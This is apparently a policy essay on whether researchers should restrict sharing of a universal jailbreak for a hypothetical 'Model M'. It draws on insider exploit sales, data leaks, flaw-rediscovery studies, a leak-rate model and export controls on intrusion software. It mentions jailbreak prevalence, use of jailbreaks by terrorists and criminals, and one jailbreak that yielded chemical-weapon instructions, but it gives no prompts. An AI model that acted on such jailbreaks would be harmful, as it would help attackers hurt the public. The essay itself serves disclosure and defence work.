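Peter Williams, the former Australian intelligence employee in Uren's account, did not need to apply for access because he worked for Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes exploits only for the US government and its allies. Trenchant kept its sensitive code on a network that was not connected to the internet.

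That protected the code from outside hackers but not from Williams. According to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer*, he copied exploits onto a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney. He moved them to a personal computer, removed anything that identified him or his employer, and sent them to the Russian broker Operation Zero.

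Williams signed his first contract, worth about $240,000, in April 2022 under the name John Taylor, and one in 2023 for $2 million. By June 2025 he had sold at least eight exploits or exploit components. The promised payments totaled more than $4 million, and court documents record that he received over $1.3 million. Few jailbreaks would sell for that much, so the temptation in a jailbreak scheme would probably be smaller. But an academic who had signed an NDA would also have far less to lose than Williams did.

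In October 2024, two and a half years after the first sale, Trenchant learned that a foreign broker was selling a leaked component of one of its products. The tip probably came from the FBI. Williams became general manager that month, and the company had him oversee the person running its internal investigation. The investigation concluded that the only person who had compromised the secure network was a former employee who had improperly connected a device to the internet.

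In February 2025 Williams suspended another employee, whom the company then fired. The man later learned from a colleague that the company suspected him of leaking exploits for the Chrome browser. He denies leaking them. Williams may have been diverting suspicion from himself, though the court documents don't address this. In June Williams agreed to another sale, for $500,000, though he knew the FBI was investigating. Agents confronted him with their evidence in August, and he confessed.

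In February 2026 a federal court sentenced a former L3Harris executive to 87 months in prison for selling stolen zero-day exploits. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* reports an official estimate that the thefts cost the contractor $35 million. That figure is little guide to the harm done to anyone else. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the broker Operation Zero the same day and said the broker had resold some of the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. The court heard the company and the intelligence agencies describe the damage in a closed session, so outsiders can't tell who used the exploits or against whom.

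One lesson for a jailbreak scheme is that nobody with access to the material should supervise an investigation into a leak. This is hard in a small organisation, where the people who understand a jailbreak well enough to investigate are often the people who had access to it. The scheme could arrange for an outside investigator in advance.

### The Coruna iPhone exploit kit

It is disputed whether Trenchant was the source of Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits. The court records in the Williams case can't settle this because they don't identify the software he stole. Daring Fireball's *Google’s Threat Intelligence Group on Coruna, a Powerful iOS Exploit Kit* (2026) calls the kit's origin mysterious. Williams made some of his sales while Google was seeing people use Coruna, but that is weak evidence of a connection.

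Google's *Coruna* (2026) has better information about who used the kit, which it traces through three groups. In February 2025 Google saw a customer of a surveillance company using it. That July a suspected Russian espionage group used it against Ukrainians, and a Chinese group then used it to make money. The security company iVerify found the kit independently, according to SecurityWeek's *Nation-State iOS Exploit Kit ‘Coruna’ Found Powering Global Attacks*.

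Nobody has shown publicly how the kit passed from one group to the next. Google's researchers think there is probably an active market for exploits, in which case each buyer could also have resold it. Most of the flaws were years old, and Apple had fixed most of them, possibly all, as Help Net Security's *Coruna* notes. The kit could still work against people who had not updated their phones.

### UK Biobank's health data

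UK Biobank holds health information on 500,000 volunteers and lets approved researchers study it. Its experience is evidence about how vetted recipients behave, although its data would not help anyone attack an AI model. UK Biobank reviews each application, and the researcher's institution signs a contract to keep the data secure. Researchers must also work on a restricted online platform in Britain.

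In April 2026 UK Biobank found volunteers' data on sale on a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. The data had gone to researchers at three academic institutions. In his letter to volunteers, *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, the chief executive called this a clear breach of the institutions' contracts, but he did not say who had posted the listings or how the data had left the institutions' control.

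Alibaba removed the three listings with help from the British and Chinese governments, and UK Biobank was advised that nobody had bought the data. The files contained no names or addresses. They could include each person's sex, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status, lifestyle habits and measurements from biological samples, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026). Collins had no evidence that anybody had identified a volunteer against their will, though someone could have copied the data before the listings came down.

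UK Biobank suspended the three institutions and the individuals involved, then paused everyone's access to the platform while it added controls. A strict limit on the size of exported files is meant to let researchers take out their results but very little of the underlying data. Staff will check exports daily for suspicious behaviour. UK Biobank also planned to introduce an automated system around the end of 2026 to stop volunteers' data from leaving the platform.

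A secure research environment protects data much less if users can download large files from it. UK Biobank can use file size as a warning sign because records on half a million people take up a lot of space. A jailbreak prompt may be only a few paragraphs long, so it would easily fit within any limit that still let researchers export a chart. To prevent such leaks, somebody would have to read every export, or the environment would have to return only scores.

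### Early word of the PHP flaws

About 70% of websites run on PHP, a programming language. The PHP Foundation, which supports its development, says a developer noticed the first signs of a serious flaw in 2024, but the fix stalled for months (David, 2026, *Check Your PHP Version*). In August 2026, researchers using AI showed how dangerous the flaw was. A team at the security firm Calif built working exploits and told the foundation (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*).

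PHP's security team planned to publish two critical flaws, together with their patches, on October 21. A day earlier, someone using the name petecooper posted the flaws' tracking numbers, the general type of attack and the affected PHP versions on the forum Hacker News. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) notes that the post gave the wrong release date and a higher severity score than PHP's own. These mistakes suggest that the poster had heard the news second-hand. It isn't clear whether the original source was an approved recipient of the embargoed details.

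The leaked information was roughly at the second level of detail in the Model M example. PHP's team kept to its schedule but reserved the right to release the patches sooner if details emerged or attacks began. European and British authorities told organisations to prepare, which gave some defenders useful notice.

Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). That was three days before the forum post, so the post can't have caused it. The attacker could have learned of the flaws from an earlier leak or found them independently. Mass activity began soon after the patches came out, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026), but attempts are much easier to count than successful attacks.

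By late October nobody had reported mass exploitation. Adrian Sanabria, a security analyst, wrote that attackers had exploited the flaws on decoy servers but that he had seen no evidence of real breaches. As far as he could tell, none of the publicly available exploits worked, while Calif and another firm, Trail of Bits, had working ones that they were keeping private. A headline on Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described an exploit that "ravages servers", which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

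The two firms deserve only part of the credit, because the flaws were very hard to exploit and the publicity led many website owners to patch quickly. Sanabria also expected that someone would eventually reproduce the exploits, and warned that criminals may have working code long before it appears in public. Still, withholding the exploits probably gave website owners more time, even though the flaws were widely known. If news of a jailbreak spreads, its finder could likewise keep withholding the prompt.

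### What the cases can say about leak rates

A rough count of leaks is easier for Microsoft than for the other organisations. It names its members, and it issued roughly 200 monthly rounds of fixes between MAPP's launch and July 2025. In that time MAPP had one confirmed leak, in 2012, and two suspected ones. This looks like a good record for a program with about 80 members, although even a small risk from each member adds up across the group.

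The true number of leaks could be higher. DPTech's leak was discovered because the code appeared in public, and Trenchant's because a broker offered the material for sale. UK Biobank's data turned up on a shopping site. If a MAPP member told an intelligence agency about a flaw, and the agency used it against only a handful of targets, Microsoft might never find out.

News coverage has the opposite effect, making leaks look more common than they are. Reporters have nothing to write about when all 80 firms keep quiet for a month, and people running a successful scheme have little reason to draw attention to its secrets. Secrecy seems to have lasted in the PHP case, where maintainers knew of a bug for two years before the public did, apparently without a damaging leak. But they may not have realised how serious the bug was, and so may not have seen it as a secret they could sell.

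Calculating a leak rate also requires a count of the people who had access. Microsoft's list of members doesn't show which firms received details of a particular flaw, and each firm may have shown them to two employees or fifty. Three institutions at UK Biobank would be a bad result out of 30 and a much better one out of 3,000. A jailbreak scheme could publish how many people received each item, how long they had it before any public release, and how many breaches it confirmed. Outsiders could then compare schemes, and the figures would be of little help to an attacker.

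These figures would still leave out cases like the SharePoint attacks, in which nobody can tell whether there was a leak. If the Model M prompt appeared word for word on a forum, the researcher could be fairly confident that a recipient had leaked it. But a similar prompt might have come from a recipient who reworded the original, or from a stranger who found the same weakness independently.

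## Whether attackers find the same attacks themselves

An attacker who finds the Model M jailbreak independently can use it as well as one who has a leaked copy. Restricting access can therefore only delay misuse, even if every approved recipient keeps the secret. The delay is useful if the maker of Model M fixes the model before an attacker rediscovers the jailbreak or obtains a copy. The best measurements of how long rediscovery takes come from software security.

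### Two estimates of rediscovery in software

In 2017, two groups published estimates of how often different people find the same software flaws. There was a debate at the time over whether the US government should keep flaws secret for its own use. If other people soon find the same flaws, secrecy leaves the public exposed and gains the government little.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied exploits collected by a private group whose customers include governments. Ablon and Bogart did the work for RAND, an American research organisation, and kept the group's name secret. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used software developers' records of the flaws people report to them.

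| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 207 exploits from one private group, 2002–2016 | 2,679 flaws, nearly all serious, in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, 2009–2017 |
| What counts as rediscovery | Someone outside the group makes the flaw public | A second party reports the same flaw to the developer |
| Main result | 5.76% in a typical year, 0.87% in a typical 90 days | 12.7% overall |
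| Range | About 40% over the whole 14 years | From 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android |

The difference is largest over short periods. Second parties had reported 20.2% of the Android flaws within three months, while under 1% of the private group's exploits became public in a typical three-month period.

This is partly because the two collections contain different kinds of flaw. The private group chose flaws useful for breaking into systems, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups use different search methods from people who report flaws publicly. Automated testing often finds different flaws from those an expert finds by reading code. More people also find the easier flaws. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe flaws but 28.1% of those one level less severe.

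The studies also count different finders. If a rival intelligence agency found one of the private group's flaws and kept quiet, Ablon and Bogart would have counted the flaw as still secret, so their figure probably underestimates how often anyone else finds the same flaw. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as found twice when any two separate parties reported it, including the developer's own staff. Their count also misses attackers, because criminals don't report the flaws they find.

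Over 60% of the rediscoveries that Herr and colleagues found in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Some of this clustering must occur because their records cover rediscovery only until a patch is public, after which people have little reason to report the flaw.

Both sets of data are flawed. Herr and colleagues had to revise their first version after learning that Google's automated testing system had generated many of the duplicate reports for Chrome. The OpenSSL records have the opposite problem, because they undercount rediscoveries. They omit the best-known one in the field, that of Heartbleed, a flaw in the library that went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL credited only the Google researcher.

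The two studies may also be closer than their headline figures. Ablon and Bogart estimated from 127 of the exploits that one lasts 6.9 years on average before an outsider finds it. They assumed a constant chance of discovery, which fitted their data reasonably well. On that assumption, an average life of 6.9 years means a chance of about 13% a year, more than double the usually quoted 5.76%. The lower figure is a median across years, so a few years with many discoveries hardly affect it, and it comes from a larger set of exploits. The 13% is close to the 12.7% of Herr and colleagues partly by luck, but about 10% a year seems a fair reading of both studies for serious software flaws.

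A quarter of the exploits lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart checked whether features such as the type of flaw or the software affected could predict how long an exploit lasts, and found no statistically significant predictors. Their sample was small, so they could have missed a real pattern. For now, someone who restricts a finding can't tell from its type whether it will stay secret for months or a decade.

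Jailbreaks probably resemble the flaws in *Taking Stock* more than those in the private collection, because many hobbyists and researchers attack the same few models with techniques they learn from one another. Attackers may also need very little help to find the same jailbreak. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that an experienced person can find a flaw after just a hint that it exists in a particular piece of code. Exploit developers also tend to swarm to code in which somebody has just found a flaw. The Model M researcher might therefore shorten the time her attack stays secret by publishing even its broad type, the second of the four levels of detail.

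### Whether publication brings more attacks

Delaying attackers does little good if they rarely use what they read. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang tested this with 14 honeypots in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006). Honeypots are computers that serve no legitimate purpose, so unexpected traffic is easy to recognise as an attack. The researchers matched traffic from nine periods in 2002 and 2003 against 328 randomly chosen flaws, then compared flaws that became public with flaws that stayed secret over the same period.

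Publishing a flaw without a patch added about 0.74 attacks per computer per day. Patching a flaw that was already public removed about 0.48. Patching a secret flaw, which also reveals it, added about 0.25, although the margin of error includes zero. In another analysis, Arora and colleagues allowed for fixed differences between the flaws, and the effect of publication shrank to about 0.11. Attackers had used only 44 of the 328 flaws, so a few frequently attacked ones could change the results considerably. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction.

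Attackers seem to have learned from the patches. On average, the first attack came 16 days after publication if a patch came out with the announcement, and 40 days after if there was none. The maker of Model M could avoid this problem by updating the model on its own servers. Some of the attacks in the data came before publication, by 253 days on average. Those attackers had either found the flaws themselves or learned of them from someone who had.

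*Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) studied markets in which companies pay researchers for flaws, as the Zero Day Initiative does. These markets are closer to a gated scheme, and critics feared that the details of the flaws would leak. In two years of security alerts, attackers appeared to take longer to exploit flaws sold this way, and the total number of alerts appeared to fall. The study found no drop in the likelihood that attackers would eventually exploit a flaw, but that finding is less secure because later work on the same question did find a lower risk.

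Other comparisons of full and limited disclosure also suggest that attacks come earlier after full disclosure. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) reports that after full disclosure, attacks spread faster, reached more of the possible targets and were more likely to start on any given day. According to a Temple University course summary of that study, the attacks came earlier but their total number stayed about the same. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, which uses alerts from 960 clients of an American security company, reports slightly fewer attacks in total after immediate disclosure.

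Lemos, in *Network Defenders Have About a Week to Patch Flaw, Study Finds*, cites a much more alarming figure from a 2012 paper, in which attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times after zero-days became public. This is the most extreme case in that paper. It is compatible with the other results, because a zero-day that one group has used against a few chosen targets starts from almost no attacks.

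This evidence suggests that restricting access delays attacks more reliably than it prevents them. For software, delay is often enough, because many of the delayed attacks reach computers whose owners have already installed the patch. But if nobody has fixed Model M, a delayed attack works as well as it would have on the first day.

### How easily attackers find a working jailbreak

Someone who wants forbidden answers from Model M can use any universal jailbreak, not just the one the researcher found. The software studies measure how often different people find the same flaw, so they understate how soon an attacker will have a jailbreak that works.

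Ablon and Bogart discuss a version of this problem. A low rediscovery rate may mean that flaws are very hard to find, or that they are so plentiful that two people rarely find the same one. If flaws are hard to find, keeping one secret protects people. If they are plentiful, an attacker who misses one will probably find another, so hiding or fixing a single flaw achieves little.

At least some leading models seem to have many universal jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report tens to hundreds in two of the four models tested. Suppose a model has 50, and attackers have a 5% chance of finding each one within a year, which is close to the lower software figure. If the discoveries are independent, attackers have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of finding at least one that year. Completely removing one of the 50 would still leave that chance at about 92%.

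The independence assumption overstates the attackers' chances, since someone who fails with one technique may well fail with similar ones. The maker of Model M may also be able to block a whole family of jailbreaks at once with a good classifier. And if a model has only two or three universal jailbreaks, each is worth keeping secret. Before restricting a jailbreak, its finder should therefore ask how hard it would be to find another that does the same job. The discoverability score on Anthropic's severity scale doesn't quite measure this, because it describes how easily attackers can get the original jailbreak.

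Some attackers are looking for ways to attack AI models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

Attackers may not need to find new attacks, because older ones still work on many models. In the MLCommons benchmark, which uses only known attacks, Maple and colleagues found that the share of unsafe answers across the eight open-weight models rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for disguised ones. The increases were largest for requests about violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons.

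Under attack, the share of unsafe answers rose by about 21 percentage points in the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer. The average increase across all eight models was 7.57 points, so the five larger models together must have shown almost no increase. Three of the larger models actually gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have recognised the disguise and refused, or failed to understand the rewritten request. The automated judge also tends to mark safe answers as unsafe. The link with size is tentative because it is based on only eight models.

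These figures don't measure the chance that a determined attacker succeeds. Maple and colleagues averaged over 11 attacks and used a single message each time, while an attacker can pick whichever attack works best on a model and try again after a refusal. Still, the results suggest that keeping a new jailbreak secret would do little to protect the weakest small models, which people can already break with old ones. It could do more to protect a large model that resists every published jailbreak.

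### Rediscovery with the help of AI

Both 2017 studies describe people working with the tools of the time. Their reasoning suggests that AI could raise rediscovery rates, because people who ask the same few AI models to look for flaws are searching in much the same way. Herr and colleagues point out that rediscovery often happens because two parties use similar or identical tools, and that attackers can adopt any widely available tool. Ablon and Bogart note that even deeply buried flaws could turn up repeatedly if researchers all search in the same way.

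Some recent cases fit this prediction. A researcher reproduced the 2025 SharePoint attack with help from Google's Gemini. In 2026, the Calif team used AI to build working exploits for a PHP flaw. A developer had noticed the first signs of that flaw two years earlier. When Amazon's researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify software flaws, Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same ones. These cases are evidence that AI can repeat a discovery, but they don't establish how often it does, because people seldom report searches that found nothing.

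The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, announced that while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods. They told the US government first and say the public faces no immediate threat. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

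The announcement doesn't establish that the two companies found the same weaknesses, so this may not be rediscovery in the strict sense. But two separate teams got the same kind of result closely enough together to announce it jointly, which suggests that the results depended heavily on having a sufficiently capable model. If so, the secret may last only until another developer has a comparable model, however well the two companies guard their methods. Others also learn from the announcement that there is something to find, which is the kind of hint that exploit developers say they need.

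The companies say that the weaknesses don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, so switching to those standards would be a defence. In the same statement, both companies brought forward their switch to the first half of 2027. Other organisations may take longer, and attackers who rediscover the weaknesses could use them against anyone who has not switched.

### A simple model of the delay

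The risks of rediscovery and leaks can be combined in one formula. Let r be the yearly rate at which attackers rediscover an attack, and p the yearly rate at which each approved recipient leaks it. With n recipients, leaks occur at a total rate of np, so attackers obtain the attack at a rate of r + np. If the fix arrives after T years, the chance that attackers get the attack first is:

1 − exp(−(r + np)T)

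Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The term exp(−(r + np)T) is the chance that the secret lasts until the fix, so 1 minus this term is the chance that it doesn't.

If r is 0.5 and p is 0.005, both invented values, attackers have about a 39% chance of rediscovering the Model M jailbreak within a year, and each recipient has about a 1 in 200 chance of leaking it.

| Approved recipients | Attackers first, if the fix takes 30 days | Attackers first, if the fix takes two years |
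|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 63% |
| 20 | 5% | 70% |
| 200 | 12% | 95% |

If the researcher published the prompt immediately, every figure would be 100%. Restriction is therefore very effective when the fix takes 30 days, even with 200 recipients. Over two years, restricting the prompt to 200 recipients has a 5% chance of keeping it secret, and telling nobody would also fail more than half the time.

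Leaks account for more of the total rate as the group grows. With 20 recipients, rediscovery accounts for five-sixths of the total, so stricter vetting can't reduce the total much. The two risks are equal at 100 recipients, which is r divided by p, and with 200, leaks account for two-thirds.

Each extra recipient makes a leak a little more likely, so admitting one is worthwhile only if that person's work shortens T or limits the damage by enough to compensate. Under the formula, going from 20 recipients to 21 raises the total rate from 0.6 to 0.605. To keep the risk the same, the new recipient must bring the fix forward by about 0.8%, which is six hours out of 30 days or six days out of two years. An engineer who builds safeguards could easily do that, but someone who only wants to read the prompt out of professional interest would not.

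A recipient who can't speed up the fix may still limit the damage, for example by helping another company watch for the attack. If the fix takes two years, the 21st recipient would have to reduce the expected harm by about 0.4%. These thresholds are low, which favours admitting useful people fairly freely, but they depend on the leak rate. If p were ten times higher, the 21st recipient would have to shorten the two years by more than three weeks.

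Sharing with a large group is harder to justify than sharing with a single recipient. Expanding from 20 to 200 recipients multiplies the total rate by 2.5, so a fix that would have taken 30 days must arrive in 12. The first few experts might speed up the fix that much, but the hundredth probably adds very little.

### What the model leaves out

The formula treats leaks as independent. If recipients share an employer or store the prompt on the same server, one break-in could expose many copies. For a given leak rate per person, the chance of at least one leak is then lower than the formula implies. If recipients show the prompt to colleagues, the chance is higher than the formula implies, because the true n is larger than the recorded n.

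The leak rate is also hard to estimate. Microsoft's programme for security firms had one confirmed leak and two suspected ones over about 17 years. If it had 80 members throughout, that is 0.0007 to 0.002 leaks per firm per year, well below the invented rate of 0.005. But this counts only detected or suspected leaks, and Microsoft shares most of its details for a couple of weeks at most, not for a year.

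Assuming constant rates is also a simplification. A constant rate fitted Ablon and Bogart's data reasonably well over many years, but the rate for jailbreaks could jump after a hint or a news story and rise steadily as AI models improve. A higher rediscovery rate weakens the case for restriction. If r were 5 instead of 0.5, attackers would have about a 34% chance of finding the jailbreak within 30 days, whether the researcher had told nobody or 20 people. Leaks would add little to the risk, so the researcher might as well share the prompt with anyone who could help fix the model.

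The model's maker partly controls T and may be slow to act. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A researcher in that position can't assume that T is 30 days. The formula also holds only if a fix ends the danger, but a new classifier may block most attempts and still let the jailbreak work occasionally.

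Finally, the formula treats a teenager who obtains the jailbreak the same as a terrorist group, and it leaves out how long an attacker has the jailbreak before the fix. An attacker who gets it a day before the fix can do much less than one who has it for a year. Recipients who shorten T therefore reduce both the chance of misuse and the time available for it, which is another reason to favour them.

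### Open-weight models that nobody can fix

If the jailbreak works on an open-weight model, no fix can reach all the copies. T is effectively infinite, and the chance that attackers eventually obtain the jailbreak approaches 100% however few people know about it. Restriction can still change the average delay, which is 1/(r + np). With the same invented values, the delay is two years if the researcher tells nobody, 20 months with 20 recipients and 8 months with 200.

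The real delay may be shorter. Attackers can test an open-weight model on their own computers, where no company can notice repeated attempts and close their accounts, so r is probably higher for an open-weight model than for a similar model that its developer hosts.

Extra recipients can no longer justify their access by speeding up a fix for the copies already in circulation, so they have to limit the damage in some other way. A company that offers the model to its customers could put a classifier in front of its own copy. The developer could train the next version to resist the attack, which would protect people who switch but wouldn't stop an attacker who keeps the old one. If the jailbreak gets the model to help with hacking, security teams could look for the flaws the model is likely to find and patch them first.

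The delay is useful only if someone uses it for this kind of work. If 20 recipients can do nearly all of the work, admitting another 180 would shorten the delay by a year on average and get little more done. If nobody can do any of the work, the researcher has no defensive reason to share the prompt, and keeping it to herself gives the longest delay.

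## Export controls on intrusion software and their cost to defenders

A researcher may need a government's permission to share the details of an attack with someone in another country who could help defend against it. Ron Fouchier needed a Dutch export licence to send his bird flu manuscript to an American journal. In 2013 a group of governments agreed to require licences for exports of some hacking technology as well. They were targeting companies that sold spyware to repressive governments, but many of the loudest complaints came from people who find and fix security flaws.

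### Why governments decided to control spyware

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states, 41 at the time, that coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. The members keep common lists of controlled items and revise them by consensus each December. The arrangement is voluntary, and a new item has legal force only where national law adopts it, which happens automatically in some countries. According to Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*, Israel's export law refers to the relevant list "as periodically updated", while South Africa's referred to the 2010 lists, so later additions had no effect there.

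After the Arab uprisings of 2011, archives from the fallen governments showed that Western companies had sold them surveillance and censorship technology. Anderson (2015) and five advocacy groups, including Human Rights Watch, described this evidence in *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce*. Campaigners worried about products such as FinFisher, spyware sold to governments. Its users had allegedly targeted some 77 computers in Bahrain, including those of human rights lawyers, activists and politicians, according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015).

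Britain led the effort to control spyware. France backed a related control on systems that monitor a whole country's internet traffic, after evidence emerged that a French company had supplied one to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. Human rights were one motive, and IFEX cites a newspaper report that Western intelligence agencies also worried about other states using such monitoring technology for espionage or to block cyberattacks.

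### What the members controlled

The members defined intrusion software as software "specially designed or modified to avoid detection" by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also extract data, change data, or alter a program's "standard execution path" so that the program follows instructions from outside. Spyware and most exploits fit this description.

The members controlled the systems for creating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. In export law, "technology" includes technical information, such as an explanation in an email. In FinFisher's case, the program that hides on an activist's laptop is intrusion software. The seller needs a licence for the system that plants this program through fake websites or software updates and then sends it commands.

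British officials told Privacy International that they had chosen this indirect approach to protect research. If governments controlled intrusion software itself, researchers could not freely exchange malware samples, and anyone with an infected laptop might need a licence to carry it across a border.

Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) argued in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security Research...* that the approach would not work. Programmers change the execution path of other people's software for many innocent reasons. Microsoft's Detours library does this to patch and monitor programs, and BlackICE, an early firewall for home computers, did it to Windows to install itself. Tools for building such software could therefore need licences too. Bratus and colleagues also thought exempting samples would help researchers less than it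 seemed, because researchers learn mostly from one another's methods and tools.

### One researcher under the 2015 US proposal

The United States took longer than other members to adopt the controls. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licences, proposed to require a licence for every destination except Canada (*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2015).

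Suppose an American researcher finds an unknown flaw in a German company's product and writes an exploit for it. She wants to send a colleague at a German university the exploit code, a description of the flaw's cause, and an explanation of how to build an exploit that works reliably against modern protections.

She could have sent the code freely, as the bureau confirmed in an FAQ that Bratus (2015) quotes in his formal objection to the proposal. She could also have sent the description, because the bureau did not intend to control information about how to find a flaw, what causes it or how to test it. But the explanation would have needed a licence, because the proposal counted "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" as technology for developing intrusion software.

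She would have applied to the bureau, described the technical capabilities in a letter and handed over source code if asked. The bureau planned to look favourably on exports to business partners in certain friendly countries. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Broad New Licensing Requirements for Exports Involving Cybersecurity Technology* (2015) explains that such a partner had to have continuing contracts with the exporter. A university colleague would probably not have qualified, so officials would have judged the request on its merits.

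Officials would also have applied a presumption of refusal to any item that had or supported "zero-day exploit capabilities". The bureau later explained that this meant products with zero-days built in, not the zero-days themselves. That did not reassure Bratus, who argued that a good explanation of an unknown flaw gives the reader the capability to exploit it.

Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even within the United States. Many of Bratus's graduate students at Dartmouth College were foreign nationals, so he expected to need licences to discuss their own research with them.

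### Why publication was the easiest legal choice

The researcher could have avoided the procedure by publishing. Export rules do not apply to published information, and the bureau extended this exemption to material intended for publication. She could have sent her explanation to a conference organiser, or to the German company, on the understanding that it would become public. If she had told the company in confidence and nobody planned to publish, the explanation could have needed a licence.

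Under the proposal, therefore, full publication needed no licence, and neither did coordinated disclosure if everyone expected the details to be published eventually. Restricted access was the only way of sharing the full details that needed a licence, although its purpose is to keep attack knowledge away from attackers. The bird flu scientists had faced the same problem.

Bratus pointed out that some flaws should never become public. Industrial control systems can stay in use for twenty years or more, and their manufacturers may have no quick way to repair them. The manufacturer and its customers then want the researcher to explain the attack fully and tell nobody else. Under the proposal, the researcher could have sent a foreign manufacturer the exploit code without a licence and left its engineers to work out the rest. Bratus warned that engineers who don't understand an attack tend to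 block only the sample they received and miss the underlying weakness.

This probably would have encouraged some researchers to publish, but the proposal never took effect, so it is hard to say how many. A cautious researcher could also have sent less information, or applied for a licence and waited. The bureau said it expected to grant broad licences for certain users and destinations, which would have reduced the paperwork.

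### The dispute over the proposal

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2015), which campaigns for civil liberties online, called the proposed rules "a disaster". A bureau official had said that the rules would control software for developing zero-days for sale but not vulnerability research. The foundation replied that researchers use the same tools for both, and that an academic proof of concept differs from a zero-day for sale only in its price.

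Security companies worried about delays. Iván Arce, who co-founded the security firm Core Security, gave Bratus the example of an American company's foreign subsidiary. Its security administrator wants to check 3,000 devices for a newly announced flaw, using a commercial testing tool that headquarters has already bought. The proposal had no exception for transfers within a company, so headquarters would have needed a licence before sending the tool to the subsidiary. Arce thought this could take from days to several weeks, while attackers could use the flaw immediately.

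Some defensive tools also seemed to need licences. One example was the sandbox, a sealed test system in which security firms run captured malicious software, because it has to communicate with that software. Cisco had recently exploited a flaw in a piece of ransomware so that victims could recover their files. Bratus argued that the control would cover tools specially designed to deliver such a rescue program, because the program defeats protections and extracts data just as an attack does.

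After these objections, more than a hundred members of Congress asked the president's national security adviser to intervene. *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* (Hall, 2016) reports that the Commerce Department had counted over 260 public comments by January 2016, nearly all negative.

The department maintained that it had never meant to target vulnerability research. Privacy International, which had campaigned for controls on spyware, largely accepted this. In its article, the group stressed that American officials did not intend to control exploits, reports of flaws or samples, and that a researcher could present an exploit at a German conference without a licence. It also reported that the bureau's first review had found only a handful of technologies that the spyware control would cover. But it called the proposal's wording extremely broad and wanted stronger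 protection for researchers.

The officials were right that finding and reporting a flaw would not have required a licence. But Bratus's main objection was about the explanation that helps a company fix the flaw properly, and the bureau confirmed in its own answers that this could need a licence.

The two camps agreed on more than their argument suggested. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also signed the joint comments with Anderson and Human Rights Watch that supported a narrow control on spyware. The signatories wanted the control on technology to apply only to transfers to governments or for military or police purposes. This would have exempted the researcher's email to a colleague at a private company, but perhaps not one to a state university.

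In 2014, Bratus and colleagues had proposed a different definition, which would have controlled "exfiltration software" that sends data off a computer without the informed permission of its user or administrator. Surveillance depends on this, while patching tools and most proofs of concept do not. The definition better matches the harm that prompted the controls. It might still have been hard to apply, because a company's monitoring software can look much like spyware if the employees don't know about it.

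### Effects in Japan and Europe

Most of these objections were predictions, but at least one effect was visible in 2015. HP, which ran the Zero Day Initiative at the time, withdrew from the mobile version of Pwn2Own, a hacking contest the initiative sponsored. The contest was due to take place in Japan that November.

HP said it withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest because import and export licences were difficult to get in real time, according to SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*. At the contest, a researcher demonstrates an attack, HP buys the details on the spot, and the maker of the phone or software gets them immediately. An HP manager told Threatpost that the company had found no clear way to do this quickly under Japan's version of the controls. HP reportedly spent about $1 million on legal advice, a figure it would not confirm.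 The contest's organiser began looking for other sponsors and, in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)* (Ruiu, 2015), called the withdrawal the first real research casualty of the controls' new wording.

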